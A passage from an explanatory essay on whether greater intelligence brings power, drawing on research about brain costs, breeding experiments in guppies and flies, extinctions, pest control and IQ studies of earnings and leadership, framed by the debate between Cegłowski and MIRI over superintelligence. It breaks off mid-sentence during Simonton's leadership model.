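The human brain makes up about 2 percent of an adult's weight but uses about 20 percent of the body's energy at rest, as *The Expensive-Tissue Hypothesis in Vertebrates* reports. A kilogram of brain therefore uses about twelve times as much energy as an average kilogram of the rest of the body. Much of the brain's energy goes to pumping ions across the membranes of nerve cells, which keeps the cells ready to fire. Other primates use only 8 to 10 percent of their energy on the brain, and other mammals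 3 to 5 percent, according to *Understanding Human Physiological Limitations and Societal Pressures in Favor of Overeating*. The brain's share is highest in human newborns, at 70 to 75 percent according to *Man the Fat Hunter*.

Large brains also take time to grow. *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals* (Gonzalez-Voyer et al., 2016) compared 474 species and found that those with larger brains for their body size have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and have smaller litters.

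### The best size is not the largest

Natural selection favours the brain size that leaves the most surviving offspring. Suppose a female whose brain is b times the current average size for her species bears 12 − 4b young in her lifetime. Her young inherit her brain size, and each survives to breed with probability b/(b + 1).

| Relative brain size | Young born | Chance that each survives | Surviving young |
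|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 33% | 3.3 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 60% | 3.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 67% | 2.7 |

Each equal increase in brain size improves an animal's chance of survival by less than the one before, but reduces the number of offspring by the same amount. The best size is 1. If survival came to depend more on intelligence, so that the probability of survival fell to b/(b + 2.4), the best size would rise to 1.2. If life became easier and the probability rose to b/(b + 0.375), the best size would fall to 0.75, and selection would make the species less intelligent.

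The animals with the largest brains in this example outlive all the others and might well win any dispute over food, but selection still removes them because they leave fewer descendants. The scarcity of highly intelligent species therefore shows that intelligence is often a net disadvantage for reproduction, not that it is useless in a contest.

### Brain size is not intelligence

Most of the evidence is about brain size, because researchers can weigh a brain far more easily than they can compare the intelligence of different species. Absolute size is a poor guide to intelligence across distantly related species. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives a range of brain weights from less than 0.1 grams in the Etruscan pygmy shrew to 9.2 kilograms in the sperm whale, whose brain is roughly seven times as heavy as a human's.

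Biologists often use encephalization, which is brain size relative to what is expected for an animal's body size. In mammals, brain mass rises roughly with the two-thirds power of body mass, according to *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments* (Sol, Bacher and colleagues, 2008). A mammal eight times as heavy as another should therefore have a brain about four times as heavy. If its brain is six times as heavy, it is 50 percent more encephalized than the smaller animal.

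Even encephalization can be a misleading measure of intelligence. *Bird brains* reports that songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size, and have more of them in the forebrain. A result about brain size is therefore only indirect evidence about intelligence, and it is more convincing when researchers have also tested what the animals can do.

### Where the energy comes from

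Humans do not use more energy at rest than other mammals of the same size, so the energy for a larger brain had to come from somewhere else in the body. In 1995 the anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed that it came from the gut, which also uses a lot of energy. Under their expensive-tissue hypothesis, human ancestors began to eat richer food, which needs less digestion, so the gut could shrink and free energy for a larger brain. *Brain size, gut size and cognitive abilities* adds that greater intelligence may have helped these ancestors find better food, so the richer diet and the larger brain could have encouraged each other.

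In 2011, Ana Navarrete and colleagues tested whether mammals with larger brains have smaller guts, as they should if the two organs compete for energy. They compared 100 species, including 23 primates. After adjusting for fat-free body mass, they found no such pattern for the gut or any other organ that uses a lot of energy. *Physical Activity Protects the Human Brain against Metabolic Stress* says that this refutes the hypothesis. The result is strong evidence against a general rule for mammals, but comparing living species cannot show what happened in one lineage some two million years ago.

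Navarrete's team found that mammals with larger brains tend to carry less fat. This may be because an animal can get through a lean season either by living off its reserves or by using its intelligence to find food that others miss. Humans are unusual in having both large brains and plenty of fat, possibly because the brain, especially a baby's, cannot go without energy for long.

Many researchers now prefer a broader version called the expensive brain hypothesis. *Elevational Variation in Organ Size and Brain–Viscera Energetic Trade-Offs* explains that, under this hypothesis, animals can meet the energy needs of a larger brain either by taking in more energy or by using less for growth, reproduction or any other energy-hungry tissue. *Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions* found smaller brains in two groups of rodents at high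 altitude, where oxygen is scarce. It also cites a trade-off between brain and testis size in bats, though this does not hold for mammals in general. The broader hypothesis fits more of the evidence, partly because it rules out fewer possible findings.

### Guppies bred for larger brains

Comparing species can't establish whether the brain itself causes these drawbacks, because species differ in so many other ways. Breeding experiments are a better test. Alexander Kotrschal's team in Sweden bred descendants of wild guppies from Trinidad, selecting some lines for large brains relative to body length and others for small ones. They did this in three separate stocks. By the fifth generation, the large-brained and small-brained lines differed by 15.4 percent in brain size and 11.9 percent in number of neurons, according to *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*.

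The larger brains seem to have helped with some tasks and not others. Large-brained females did better than small-brained ones at a learning task involving numbers. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe disputed that this showed better learning, but Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) rejected their criticism in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) found in *A larger brain confers a benefit* that large-brained males were quicker to learn the way through a maze to a female. In a later test of 96 females, in which the rewarded choice kept switching, brain size did not predict how the fish learned.

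Large-brained guppies, especially males, had smaller guts, as the expensive-tissue hypothesis predicts. Large-brained lines also had 19 percent fewer offspring. In later tests, large-brained females grew more slowly for the first ten weeks of life, and their smaller guts did not compensate by digesting food more efficiently. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, Aiello said she was wary of extending the conclusion beyond guppies and would like to see similar work on mammals such as mice.

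Kotrschal's team later put guppies in artificial streams with predatory fish. Large-brained females survived better than small-brained ones, but large-brained males did not. A line with 19 percent fewer offspring needs about 23 percent better survival to make up the difference. The net benefit of a larger brain therefore depends on how many predators there are and how often intelligence helps a guppy escape them.

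### Flies bred to learn

In 2003 Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred fruit flies for learning ability, so they did not have to infer intelligence from brain size. They offered flies two kinds of fruit jelly, one of which contained bitter quinine. Some hours later they offered both kinds without quinine, and bred the next generation from eggs laid on the kind that had not been bitter. Flies that remembered which jelly had been bitter left more descendants, and over the generations the population became better at learning.

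The researchers then made larvae from these lines compete for food against larvae of another strain. When food was scarce, the larvae bred for learning survived less often than larvae from ordinary lines facing the same competitors. Breeding for learning was therefore a handicap in this direct contest, but the larvae had nothing to learn during the test, so learning could hardly have helped them.

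Several later experiments found similar trade-offs. In *Learning ability and longevity* (2008), Burger, Kolß and colleagues report that flies bred for learning lived 15 percent shorter lives than unselected flies, and that flies bred for long life were almost 40 percent worse at learning when young. Because the trade-off appeared in both directions, it is less likely to be an accident of inbreeding in one set of flies. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) found that flies became worse at learning as they adapted to poor food.

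But the disadvantages are not always large. *What are the costs of learning?* describes parasitic wasps bred to learn quickly, which lived as long as ordinary wasps and had as many eggs and as much fat. Their learning ability drifted back towards its old level once selection stopped, which suggests that it had some small disadvantage. The wasps lived in comfortable conditions, however, and Mery and Kawecki's flies did worse when food was short, so a disadvantage may not show in well-fed animals.

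### Settling in new places

Intelligence should be most useful to an animal in unfamiliar surroundings, where it has to find new foods and avoid new predators. People have unintentionally tested this many times by moving species around the world. In 2005 Daniel Sol and colleagues found that birds with larger brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves after people released them in a new region. Larger-brained birds also tend to be more inventive.

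Sol and colleagues repeated the test in 2008 with 66 mammal species and more than 440 introductions, just over three quarters of which had produced a lasting population. Species with larger brains for their body size succeeded more often, even after adjusting for the region, the number of animals released and the range of habitats each species uses. Absolute brain size made no difference. The result was only just statistically significant when the researchers left out deer of the genus *Cervus*, which people have introduced most often, and species with only one introduction.

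The number of animals released was an even stronger predictor than relative brain size. A small group can die out through bad luck however intelligent its members are, as in the models of Neanderthal extinction. These findings fit the weak reading of the premise, that intelligence helps when other things are equal, but provide no evidence that it overcomes a large disadvantage in numbers.

Larger brains also don't help every kind of animal. Practical Fishkeeping's *Brain size not important for invasive species* reports an analysis of 133 introductions of 17 fish species that found no effect of brain size. *How to behave when marooned* summarizes a study of 40 species of crows and ravens, in which brain size did not predict which species had colonized islands. All crows have fairly large brains, though, so brain size may have varied too little for the study to detect an effect.

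### Extinction in the ice age and now

Between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, many of the world's large mammals died out, probably because of human hunting, climate change or both. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared 50 of these species with 291 surviving ones. At a given body size, the survivors had brains 83 percent larger on average.

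Much of that difference is between whole groups of animals. Giant ground sloths and the giant relatives of armadillos had small brains and died out, while some large-brained elephants survived. Allowing for differences between such groups reduces the survivors' advantage to 53 percent, and using a full evolutionary tree reduces it to 14 percent. The last figure is the best evidence on whether a larger brain helps a species outlast its close relatives. Many of the small-brained giants also lived in South America and Australia, where animals had no earlier experience of human hunters, which may have killed them regardless of brain size.

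Body mass mattered more than brain size in determining which species died out. A model based only on body mass and ancestry accounted for 81 percent of the variation in extinction. Adding brain size raised this to only 84 percent, though the improvement was unlikely to be due to chance.

Today a large brain seems to be a disadvantage. Eric Abelson compared several hundred living mammals with the official list of threatened species and found that those with brains that were larger relative to their bodies were more likely to be endangered, according to Stanford University's *Brain size might put mammals at extinction risk, Stanford research shows*. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues investigated why, using path analysis, a method that compares possible chains of cause and effect. In the best-fitting chain, large brains led to long pregnancies and late weaning, which raised the risk of extinction.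 Brain size had no detectable direct effect, helpful or harmful, in mammals as a whole, but in primates larger brains were also directly associated with greater risk.

Slow reproduction is especially dangerous for species that people hunt. The animals may be clever enough to avoid some of the hunters, but they can't have young any faster to replace those that are killed. If hunters kill 15 percent of a population each year, a species that can grow by 30 percent a year without hunting will still increase, but one that can grow by only 5 percent will shrink by about a tenth annually.

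The ice-age and modern results are compatible. Elephants count as survivors in Dembitzer's study, although they are now endangered. The small-brained giants most vulnerable to early hunters had already died out, so they are missing from any list of living species. Clever behaviour may also protect animals less against guns and habitat destruction than it did against spears. Abelson analysed carnivore fossils from the past 40 million years and found that a larger brain considerably lowered the odds of extinction for most species, though it made little difference to the largest tenth. Abelson concludes in UT Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores* that humans have completely changed which species are at risk.

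*Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa* (Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues, 2020) found that large carnivores there died out faster as hominin brains grew. This is some of the most direct evidence that a species gained at others' expense by becoming more intelligent. But hominin brains grew during most of the four million years studied, so anything else that changed steadily over that time would show a similar correlation. Changes in vegetation also matched the extinctions.

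### Two ways to survive a winter

The toy example above has a single best brain size, but some environments seem to have two. Fristoe and Botero (2019) examined 1,280 non-migratory bird species in *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*. In most of the world, the relative brain sizes of these species form a bell curve. In the far north, where winters are harsh and temperatures unpredictable, many species have large brains and many have small ones, but almost none are in between.

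Ravens and other large-brained northern birds survive by storing food, foraging in groups or switching between ways of feeding. Grouse have some of the smallest brains of any birds for their size, and they survive the same winters by eating twigs, buds and conifer needles. This food is always available, but digesting it requires a large gut that uses a lot of energy. Small-brained northern birds also tend to have large bodies, which keep them warm, and to lay many eggs, which make up for a bad year. Migratory birds do not split into large-brained and small-brained groups, so winter is probably the cause.

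Fristoe and Botero suggest that a medium-sized brain is too small to solve the problems of winter but needs so much energy that a bird can't also have a large gut or many young. To use invented numbers, suppose a grouse-like species loses 40 percent of its adults each year and raises enough young to replace 45 percent, while a raven-like species loses 10 percent and replaces 15 percent. A species in between might die out because it loses 45 percent and replaces only 30 percent. If they are right, a slightly more intelligent grouse would be worse off, even though a much more intelligent bird can do well in the same forest.

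### When intelligence pays

A large brain is more useful where conditions vary, because inherited habits are enough where conditions stay the same. In *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016) studied over 1,200 species and found larger brains in those living where plant growth varies more. It is uncertain whether the birds evolved larger brains there or could move there because they already had them.

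Quick learning can be harmful if it makes an animal abandon a good habit too soon. *The quick are the dead*, a study of pheasants released into the wild, found that birds slower to reverse a learned association survived longer.

Competition within a species can also make intelligence worth its drawbacks. Hollis and Kawecki kept male fruit flies in forced monogamy. This removed an important use for learning, because the males no longer had to find females and fight off rivals, but it did not make food or climate any easier. The New York Times (2014) reported that after a few dozen generations the flies had become worse at learning.

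How much a larger brain burdens a mother also depends on how much help she has raising her young. In birds whose chicks hatch helpless, other adults help the mother to feed them, and Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues suggest that this is why a larger brain does not reduce the number of young in these species. This help may also explain why large-brained birds, unlike large-brained mammals, do not seem to face a higher risk of extinction. Humans also share food and child care, so a mother does not have to meet the demands of her child's brain alone. AI systems may face different limits, since people pay for their computing and electricity.

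## Species that prosper without much intelligence

Many species do well alongside far more intelligent ones, like the gnats in Grace's comparison with elephants. The two animals need different things, so they have little to fight over. Gnats may annoy an elephant, but it cannot make traps or poison, so it has no way to get rid of them. Some insects even have a kind of power over elephants. African elephants avoid honeybees, and some farmers in Kenya hang beehives along fences to keep elephants away from crops. A large lead in intelligence therefore does not give control by itself. But the elephant example is weak evidence about what happens when the more intelligent species wants the same land or food and has the means to fight for it.

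### Numbers and weight

The most successful organisms by weight have no brain. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) combined hundreds of studies to estimate how much carbon each group of organisms contains.

| Group | Billion tonnes of carbon | Compared with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 450 | 7,500 times as much |
| Bacteria | 70 | about 1,200 times |
| Fish | 0.7 | about 12 times |
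| Land arthropods | 0.2 | about 3 times |
| Livestock | 0.1 | less than twice |
| Humans | 0.06 | |
| Wild mammals | 0.007 | about a ninth |

The figure for bacteria could be wrong by a factor of ten. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) later refined the estimate for land arthropods, which include insects, spiders and mites. It used about 7,000 measurements to estimate their biomass at 0.15 billion tonnes of carbon, roughly as much as humans and livestock together. The soil alone contains about 10<sup>19</sup> arthropods, more than a billion for every person.

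Humans do better on other measures. Milo (2025) reports that human biomass movement, roughly mass multiplied by distance travelled, is about 40 times that of all wild birds, land arthropods and wild land mammals combined.

A species' total weight and its movement do not measure its dominance. Livestock outweigh humans, but humans decide where the animals live and when they breed and die. About 90 percent of bacteria by weight live deep underground or beneath the seafloor, where they hardly compete with humans for anything. Humans depend too much on the bacteria in farm soil and in their own guts to destroy them, even if they knew how.

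### The Emu War

Humans have also failed against animals that did compete with them. In a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski used the Emu War against arguments about AI risk. In his version, Australian troops with fast trucks and machine guns chased emus, but the birds scattered, avoided pitched battles and won. He was partly joking, but he seriously meant that if less intelligent creatures can frustrate groups of humans with modern technology, humans might likewise frustrate a superhuman machine.

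In late 1932 about 20,000 emus moved into the wheat fields of Western Australia, and farmers who had fought in the First World War asked for machine guns. The government sent a major and two soldiers with two guns and 10,000 rounds of ammunition. At a dam, the soldiers waited for more than 1,000 emus to come close, but the gun jammed after killing 12. They once mounted a gun on a truck, but the ride was so rough that the gunner could not fire. The soldiers withdrew after six days, came back the following week and left for good in December. The major reported 986 confirmed kills, or about 5 percent of the birds, at a rate of one for every ten rounds fired.

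The emus survived mainly because Australia did not try very hard to exterminate them. The government refused later requests for soldiers but kept paying a bounty for dead emus, and hunters claimed 57,034 bounties in six months of 1934. Farmers also put up fences. In the early nineteenth century, hunters without machine guns had already helped to exterminate the small emus of King Island and Kangaroo Island, probably without intending to. The mainland emus, unlike those on the islands, had a continent to retreat to.

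MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, argues in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side. Its example is rats, which people once fought with clubs and cats and now fight with traps, poison and birth control. It also describes male mosquitoes genetically modified to have only sons, who in turn have only sons, until too few females are left to sustain the population. Researchers have since used a related technique to wipe out caged populations of a mosquito that carries malaria.

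However, killing pests in a cage is much easier than eradicating them from a continent, and pest populations also evolve between attempts to control them. Some rats in Scotland had evolved resistance to the poison warfarin within about ten years of its introduction.

### A snake on Guam

Invasive species can bring less intelligent animals into direct conflict with more intelligent ones. Birds and mammals with larger brains establish themselves somewhat more often in new places, but some of the most destructive invaders have small brains. The brown tree snake reached the Pacific island of Guam soon after the Second World War, probably in military cargo. It climbs trees at night and eats eggs, chicks and roosting adults. Guam's birds had evolved without such a predator, and within about forty years most of the native forest species had disappeared. The Mariana crow, which belongs to one of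 the most intelligent groups of birds, survived longer than most but is also gone from the wild there.

The crows might have learned to avoid the snakes with more time or somewhere safe to nest. But the snakes could also live on lizards, so they remained numerous even when birds became scarce. People have fought them with traps, dogs that search cargo, and dead mice containing paracetamol. These efforts have helped keep the snakes from settling in Hawaii, but they are still common on Guam.

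### Smallpox, rinderpest, malaria and rats

Humans have made some of their greatest efforts against diseases and pests, with very different results.

| | Where it can persist | Main means of control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Only in humans | A vaccine that protects for years | Eradicated, 1980 |
| Rinderpest, a cattle virus | In wild buffalo and antelope, but not for long without cattle | A vaccine that protects for life | Eradicated, 2011 |
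| Malaria | In mosquitoes and in people without symptoms | Drugs, bed nets, insecticides and partly effective vaccines | About 600,000 deaths a year |
| Rats | In buildings, sewers and fields | Poison and traps | Gone from hundreds of islands, common on most continents |

Neither the two viruses nor the malaria parasite has any intelligence, so a difference in intelligence cannot explain why humans defeated only the viruses. Malaria is harder to stop partly because it can spread so much more easily. If each case would otherwise lead to R new ones, a disease dies out only when people prevent more than

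1 − 1/R

of those new cases. For smallpox, R was around 5, so it was enough to prevent just over 80 percent. Health workers could also recognize cases by the rash and vaccinate everyone nearby. In the worst-affected parts of Africa, one case of malaria could lead to 100 others, so people would have to prevent more than 99 percent.

The World Health Organization began a worldwide campaign against malaria in 1955 and gave up the goal of rapid eradication in 1969. The campaign failed partly because it largely left out tropical Africa, where malaria was worst. But mosquitoes also became resistant to the insecticide DDT, and parasites to the drug chloroquine. A heavily infected person can carry a trillion parasites. If one in 10 billion happens to be resistant to a new drug, that person already has 100 resistant parasites, which multiply while the others die. A species can thus overcome a clever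 invention through large numbers and fast reproduction, without any planning.

Rats also benefit from breeding fast. Suppose a poisoning campaign kills 95 percent of a city's rats, and the population then doubles every three months. It will return to its old size in about 13 months. An elephant population growing by 7 percent a year, which is close to the maximum, would need about 44 years to recover from the same loss.

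People can kill every rat on an island, and no others can walk in to replace them. They did this on South Georgia, in the South Atlantic, by dropping poisoned bait from helicopters. The Canadian province of Alberta has stayed almost free of rats since the 1950s through constant inspections. Nobody has made a comparable effort across a whole continent, where it would cost far more and the poison would endanger other animals.

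Malaria is strong evidence against the claim that a large enough lead in intelligence overcomes any disadvantage, at least within a few generations. A defender of that claim can reply that humans may still eradicate malaria. Smallpox infected people for many centuries, and they eradicated it only in 1980, 184 years after Edward Jenner's first vaccination. But people in 1700 were presumably as intelligent as people in 1980. They lacked the vaccine and the organization to deliver it everywhere.

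### The disappearance of large mammals

Large animals have fared much worse than rats. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 11 of the 57 late ice age species of plant-eating land mammals weighing a tonne or more survived to the year 1000. Mammoths, giant ground sloths and a giant marsupial were among those that died out. Small animals mostly survived, except on islands.

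The extinctions were concentrated between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago in Australia and New Guinea, began 20,000 to 15,000 years ago in the Americas, and reached Madagascar about 1,000 years ago and New Zealand about 600 years ago. In places where no earlier hominin had lived, the well-dated extinctions came around or after the arrival of *Homo sapiens*. Africa and southern Asia, where animals had lived with hominins longest, lost the fewest species.

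Svenning and colleagues argue that climate cannot explain this pattern. Earlier ice ages were as severe but did not selectively wipe out large animals. Elephants and their relatives had lived in North America for 16 million years before they disappeared. Horses also died out there but did well when people brought them back, so the continent still suited them.

Many surviving species of large animals declined too. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* (Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs the past population sizes of 139 living species from their genomes. More than 90 percent had declined severely, starting between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, and the spread of humans explained the declines better than climate did.

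### The dispute over climate

Some researchers still think climate was the main cause of the extinctions in particular regions. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021), in *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, used radiocarbon dates to estimate how populations changed in North America. They found that large animal numbers were related to climate but not to human numbers. Broughton and Weitzel (2018), in *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes*, had used the same data and linked three extinctions to hunting and five to climate. Other researchers objected that no accurate population estimates exist for the crucial period, between 15,000 and 11,700 years ago, and Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2022) replied.

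Direct evidence of hunting is also disputed. Múlt-kor's *Mégsem a túlvadászat okozhatta a mamutok kipusztulását* (2026) reports that American researchers argue stone tools found beside mammoth bones may have belonged to scavengers instead of hunters. Australia has no known kill sites from the period, though Svenning and colleagues reply that few of this age would survive anyway. *Australia's First Peoples* re-examines an extinct kangaroo's leg bone that had seemed to show butchery, and finds that someone probably cut it after it had dried out or become a fossil. Good dates are so scarce in Australia and New Guinea that a few new ones could shift the evidence in either direction, according to *Collagen fingerprinting and sequence analysis provides a molecular phylogeny*.

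In Africa, giant herbivores began to decline long before human hunting could have been the cause, according to SciTechDaily's *Africa’s Giant Herbivores Were Disappearing Millions of Years Before Humans Could Hunt* (2026). Barkai (2026), in *Prey size and putatively fat-rich prey decline*, examined 71 collections of animal bones left by people in southern Africa over the past 250,000 years. Animals weighing more than a tonne fell from about half of the prey by weight to 8 percent. Humans may have depleted them, but Barkai cannot yet rule out other explanations.

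Climate alone is unlikely to have caused extinctions at such different times on so many continents and islands, so humans were probably the main cause worldwide. How much they contributed in any one region, especially North America or Australia, is less certain.

### Were the hunters successful because they were intelligent?

Even if humans caused most of these extinctions, greater intelligence may not be the reason. Earlier hominins also hunted large animals, and Neanderthals had brains as big as ours, yet they caused no extinctions on this scale. Svenning and colleagues attribute the difference to the denser populations and changing culture of *Homo sapiens*.

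The brown tree snake shows that a new predator can exterminate species without much intelligence. Guam's birds had no defences against it, just as the large animals of Australia and the Americas had no experience of human hunters. But the snake did this damage on one tropical island, while humans spread from the Arctic to the tropics and killed many different kinds of animals. Humans needed different weapons and methods in each place, which is better evidence that intelligence mattered than the extinctions alone, though much of that knowledge was cultural.

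### Humans and livestock take over

The total weight of mammals gives a more recent measure of human power. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and domesticated mammals combined. Humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. The Weizmann Institute, where the team works, puts wild mammals at 60 million tonnes, so they make up about 5 percent of the weight of all mammals.

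Estimates for earlier periods are much less certain. Our World in Data estimates that wild mammal biomass has fallen by roughly 85 percent over the past 100,000 years, but according to *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies*, people who cite such figures often ignore the uncertainty in them.

Cattle show why a species' numbers can be misleading. They are among the most abundant large mammals on Earth because humans dominate them, while their wild ancestor, the aurochs, is extinct.

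Since 1850, humans and their livestock have gone from about half of mammal biomass to about 95 percent, mostly through changes in farming, medicine and industry. The shift also happened far too fast for inborn human intelligence to have changed much.

### Surviving because nobody minds

A defender of the premise can say that gnats and emus survive only because humans do not care enough to remove them. Such survival is compatible with dominance, because a species that could eliminate another with an effort it would be willing to make controls whether the other lives, even if it never uses that control. But the defender has to show that humans have this ability. Otherwise indifference could explain any species' survival, and no surviving species could count against the premise.

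Deliberate attempts are the best test of whether humans can eliminate a species. The bounties on emus and the extinction of the island emus make it plausible that Australians could have exterminated the mainland emus. Humans have cleared rats from islands, which is good evidence that they can control rats locally but weaker evidence that they could clear a continent. Malaria and Guam's snakes have survived serious efforts to eliminate them, so indifference cannot explain their survival. Nor can it explain why gnats survive around elephants, which could not eliminate them even if they wanted to.

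Indifference does not protect every species either. Ice-age hunters probably did not want to exterminate mammoths, but they could have done so by killing slightly more each year than the herds could replace. A population of 10,000 that shrinks by 1 percent a year falls to 100 after about 460 years, but someone who hunted it for 40 years would see it fall by only a third. Rats, which breed quickly and live on human food and waste, have spread around the world with people, even though people would rather be rid of them.

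## Intelligence and power among individual people

Armies have given intelligence tests to millions of young men, and tax and election records show what many of them later earned and which offices they held. The highest scorers have more than their share of money, rank and office, but other factors account for most of the differences between people. If greater intelligence reliably gave people power over others, the highest scorers should have most of all three. Income and job titles are imperfect measures of power, though they are much easier to count than influence.

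### What a correlation means for two people

Researchers usually express the link between intelligence and success as a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect prediction. *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2015) collects correlations from meta-analyses, which pool many earlier studies. One is Strenze's own 2007 meta-analysis, which covers education, occupation and income.

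Suppose we pick two people at random. If test scores and success both follow a bell curve, and their correlation is r, the chance that the person with the higher score is also the more successful is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. A coin toss would be right 50 percent of the time. A correlation of 0.2 raises this to 56 percent, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 67 percent.

| Kind of success | Correlation with intelligence | Chance that the higher scorer does better |
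|---|---|---|
| Level of education | 0.56 | 69% |
| Job performance, rated by supervisors | 0.53 | 68% |
| Occupation | 0.43 | 64% |
| Productivity of a group one leads | 0.33 | 61% |
| Becoming a group's leader | 0.25 | 58% |
| Income | 0.20 | 56% |
| Success in negotiation | 0.07 | 52% |

Two people chosen at random often have similar scores, and the outcome is more predictable when the gap is larger. Someone with an IQ of 130 would out-earn someone with an IQ of 100 about 61 percent of the time if the correlation between IQ and income is 0.2, and 79 percent of the time if it is 0.5. Grace very roughly estimates the income advantage of an IQ of 130 over an average one at $6,000 to $18,500 a year.

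Negotiation is the closest thing in the table to a direct contest between two people, and intelligence hardly predicts who does better at it. But that result comes from only five studies, with 862 people in total.

Income is hard to predict from any single factor. Its correlation is 0.29 with education, 0.20 with parental income and 0.07 with conscientiousness. Parental income predicts earnings as well as intelligence does, so a person with an IQ of 130 whose parents' poverty is as rare as that IQ can expect to earn about the same as a person of average intelligence from an average family. This fits the weak reading of the premise but counts against the middle reading, that the more intelligent side usually wins despite a moderate disadvantage.

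Part of the correlation may have causes other than intelligence. Wealthy, educated parents could raise both their children's test scores and their children's later incomes. But Strenze reports that intelligence still predicts success after researchers adjust for parents' education, occupation and income. Universities and employers also select people by tests that resemble IQ tests, so high scorers may succeed partly because institutions reward high scores.

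The traits employers reward can change. *Evolving Returns to Personality* (Izadi and Tuhkuri, 2024) studied half a million Finnish men and found that the effect of cognitive skills on pay fell between 2001 and 2015, while the effect of personality traits such as extraversion rose.

Intelligence seems to predict wealth less well than income. The economist Jay Zagorsky followed 7,403 Americans for 25 years. A chart published by Macmillan gives a correlation of 0.30 between their test scores and their later income, but after adjusting for other differences between people, Zagorsky found no clear relation between intelligence and wealth.

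### The highest earners

A weak correlation in the whole population could hide a strong effect at the top, where most of the power is. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) looked for such an effect among 59,000 Swedish men who had taken a compulsory military test. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, or an IQ of about 115. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Linköping University (2023) reports that differences in prestige among high-status occupations, such as doctor, judge and member of parliament, were also unrelated to ability. The researchers suggest that luck and social background probably play a major role (University of Amsterdam, 2023).

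Data from Finland and Norway show no plateau. Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) quotes a study by Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö of more than 350,000 men in each country. Average ability rose fastest near the top of the earnings scale, where very low scorers were almost absent. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), an earlier note on the Finnish data, Terviö could not explain why Sweden should be different.

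The studies differ much more on the shape of the curve than on how intelligent top earners are. In Finland and Norway, the top 1 percent of earners scored about one standard deviation higher than men with median earnings, so they too had an average IQ of roughly 115. About one person in six scores higher than that. If earnings depended on intelligence alone, the top 1 percent would have an average IQ of about 140.

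### Politicians and chief executives

Political office gives more direct power than a high salary. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) matched military test scores to Swedish election records in *Who Becomes a Politician?* Male members of parliament scored 0.84 standard deviations above the average man and mayors 0.68, equivalent to IQs of about 113 and 110. Elected politicians also scored well above their siblings, so family privilege is not the main explanation.

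A random member of Sweden's parliament would outscore a random man on intelligence about 72 percent of the time, which is a larger difference than the slight shift Grace describes for elected representatives. Mayors score lower than members of parliament, but Swedes generally regard them as more influential than ordinary members. Doctors, lawyers and academic social scientists all outscore mayors on intelligence, but the academics have some of the lowest scores for leadership, which military psychologists assessed in an interview.

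The pattern is similar in business. *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer) used the same kind of test data for 1.3 million Swedish men, of whom 26,000 had run a company. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17 percent for cognitive ability. Scores from the psychologists' interview, which covered traits such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility, predicted who became a chief executive better than cognitive ability did, and taller men were also more likely to become one.

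When Adams and colleagues combined all three traits, the median large-company chief executive was in the top 5 percent. Even so, more than 100 times as many men in managerial jobs had a better combination and did not get such a post during the seven-year study. These posts are so few that most able managers must miss out, but if companies chose only by these traits, the men who missed out would not have better ones than the men chosen. The traits explained only about a tenth of the extra pay that chief executives of large companies receive.

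In family firms, someone can get power without winning an open contest for it. The chief executives of these firms scored lower than those of other companies, particularly those who belonged to the founding family but had not founded the business.

Some intelligent people may not want power. Science Norway reports that Knüpfer and his colleagues think many of the most able people may feel that the pay for running a company does not make up for the pressure and uncertainty. If so, the share of intelligent people in high office understates how many could get there. To measure how much intelligence helps, researchers would have to compare people who had tried equally hard to gain the same position, which few studies can do. However, most people presumably want a higher income, and intelligence correlates only weakly with income too.

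### Leaders far above their groups

A very intelligent leader may have trouble persuading ordinary people. In 1985 the psychologist Dean Simonton proposed a model in which followers understand a leader only if they are no more than about one standard deviation less intelligent. Members who are more intelligent than the leader are potential rivals. The leader's influence is the share of the group that can follow minus the share that can criticize. If the leader is z standard deviations above the group's average, and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z, then

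influence = [Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1)] − [1 − Φ(z)]

This is greatest when z = 1/2 + ln 2, or about 1.2. For a group with an average IQ of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the model gives:

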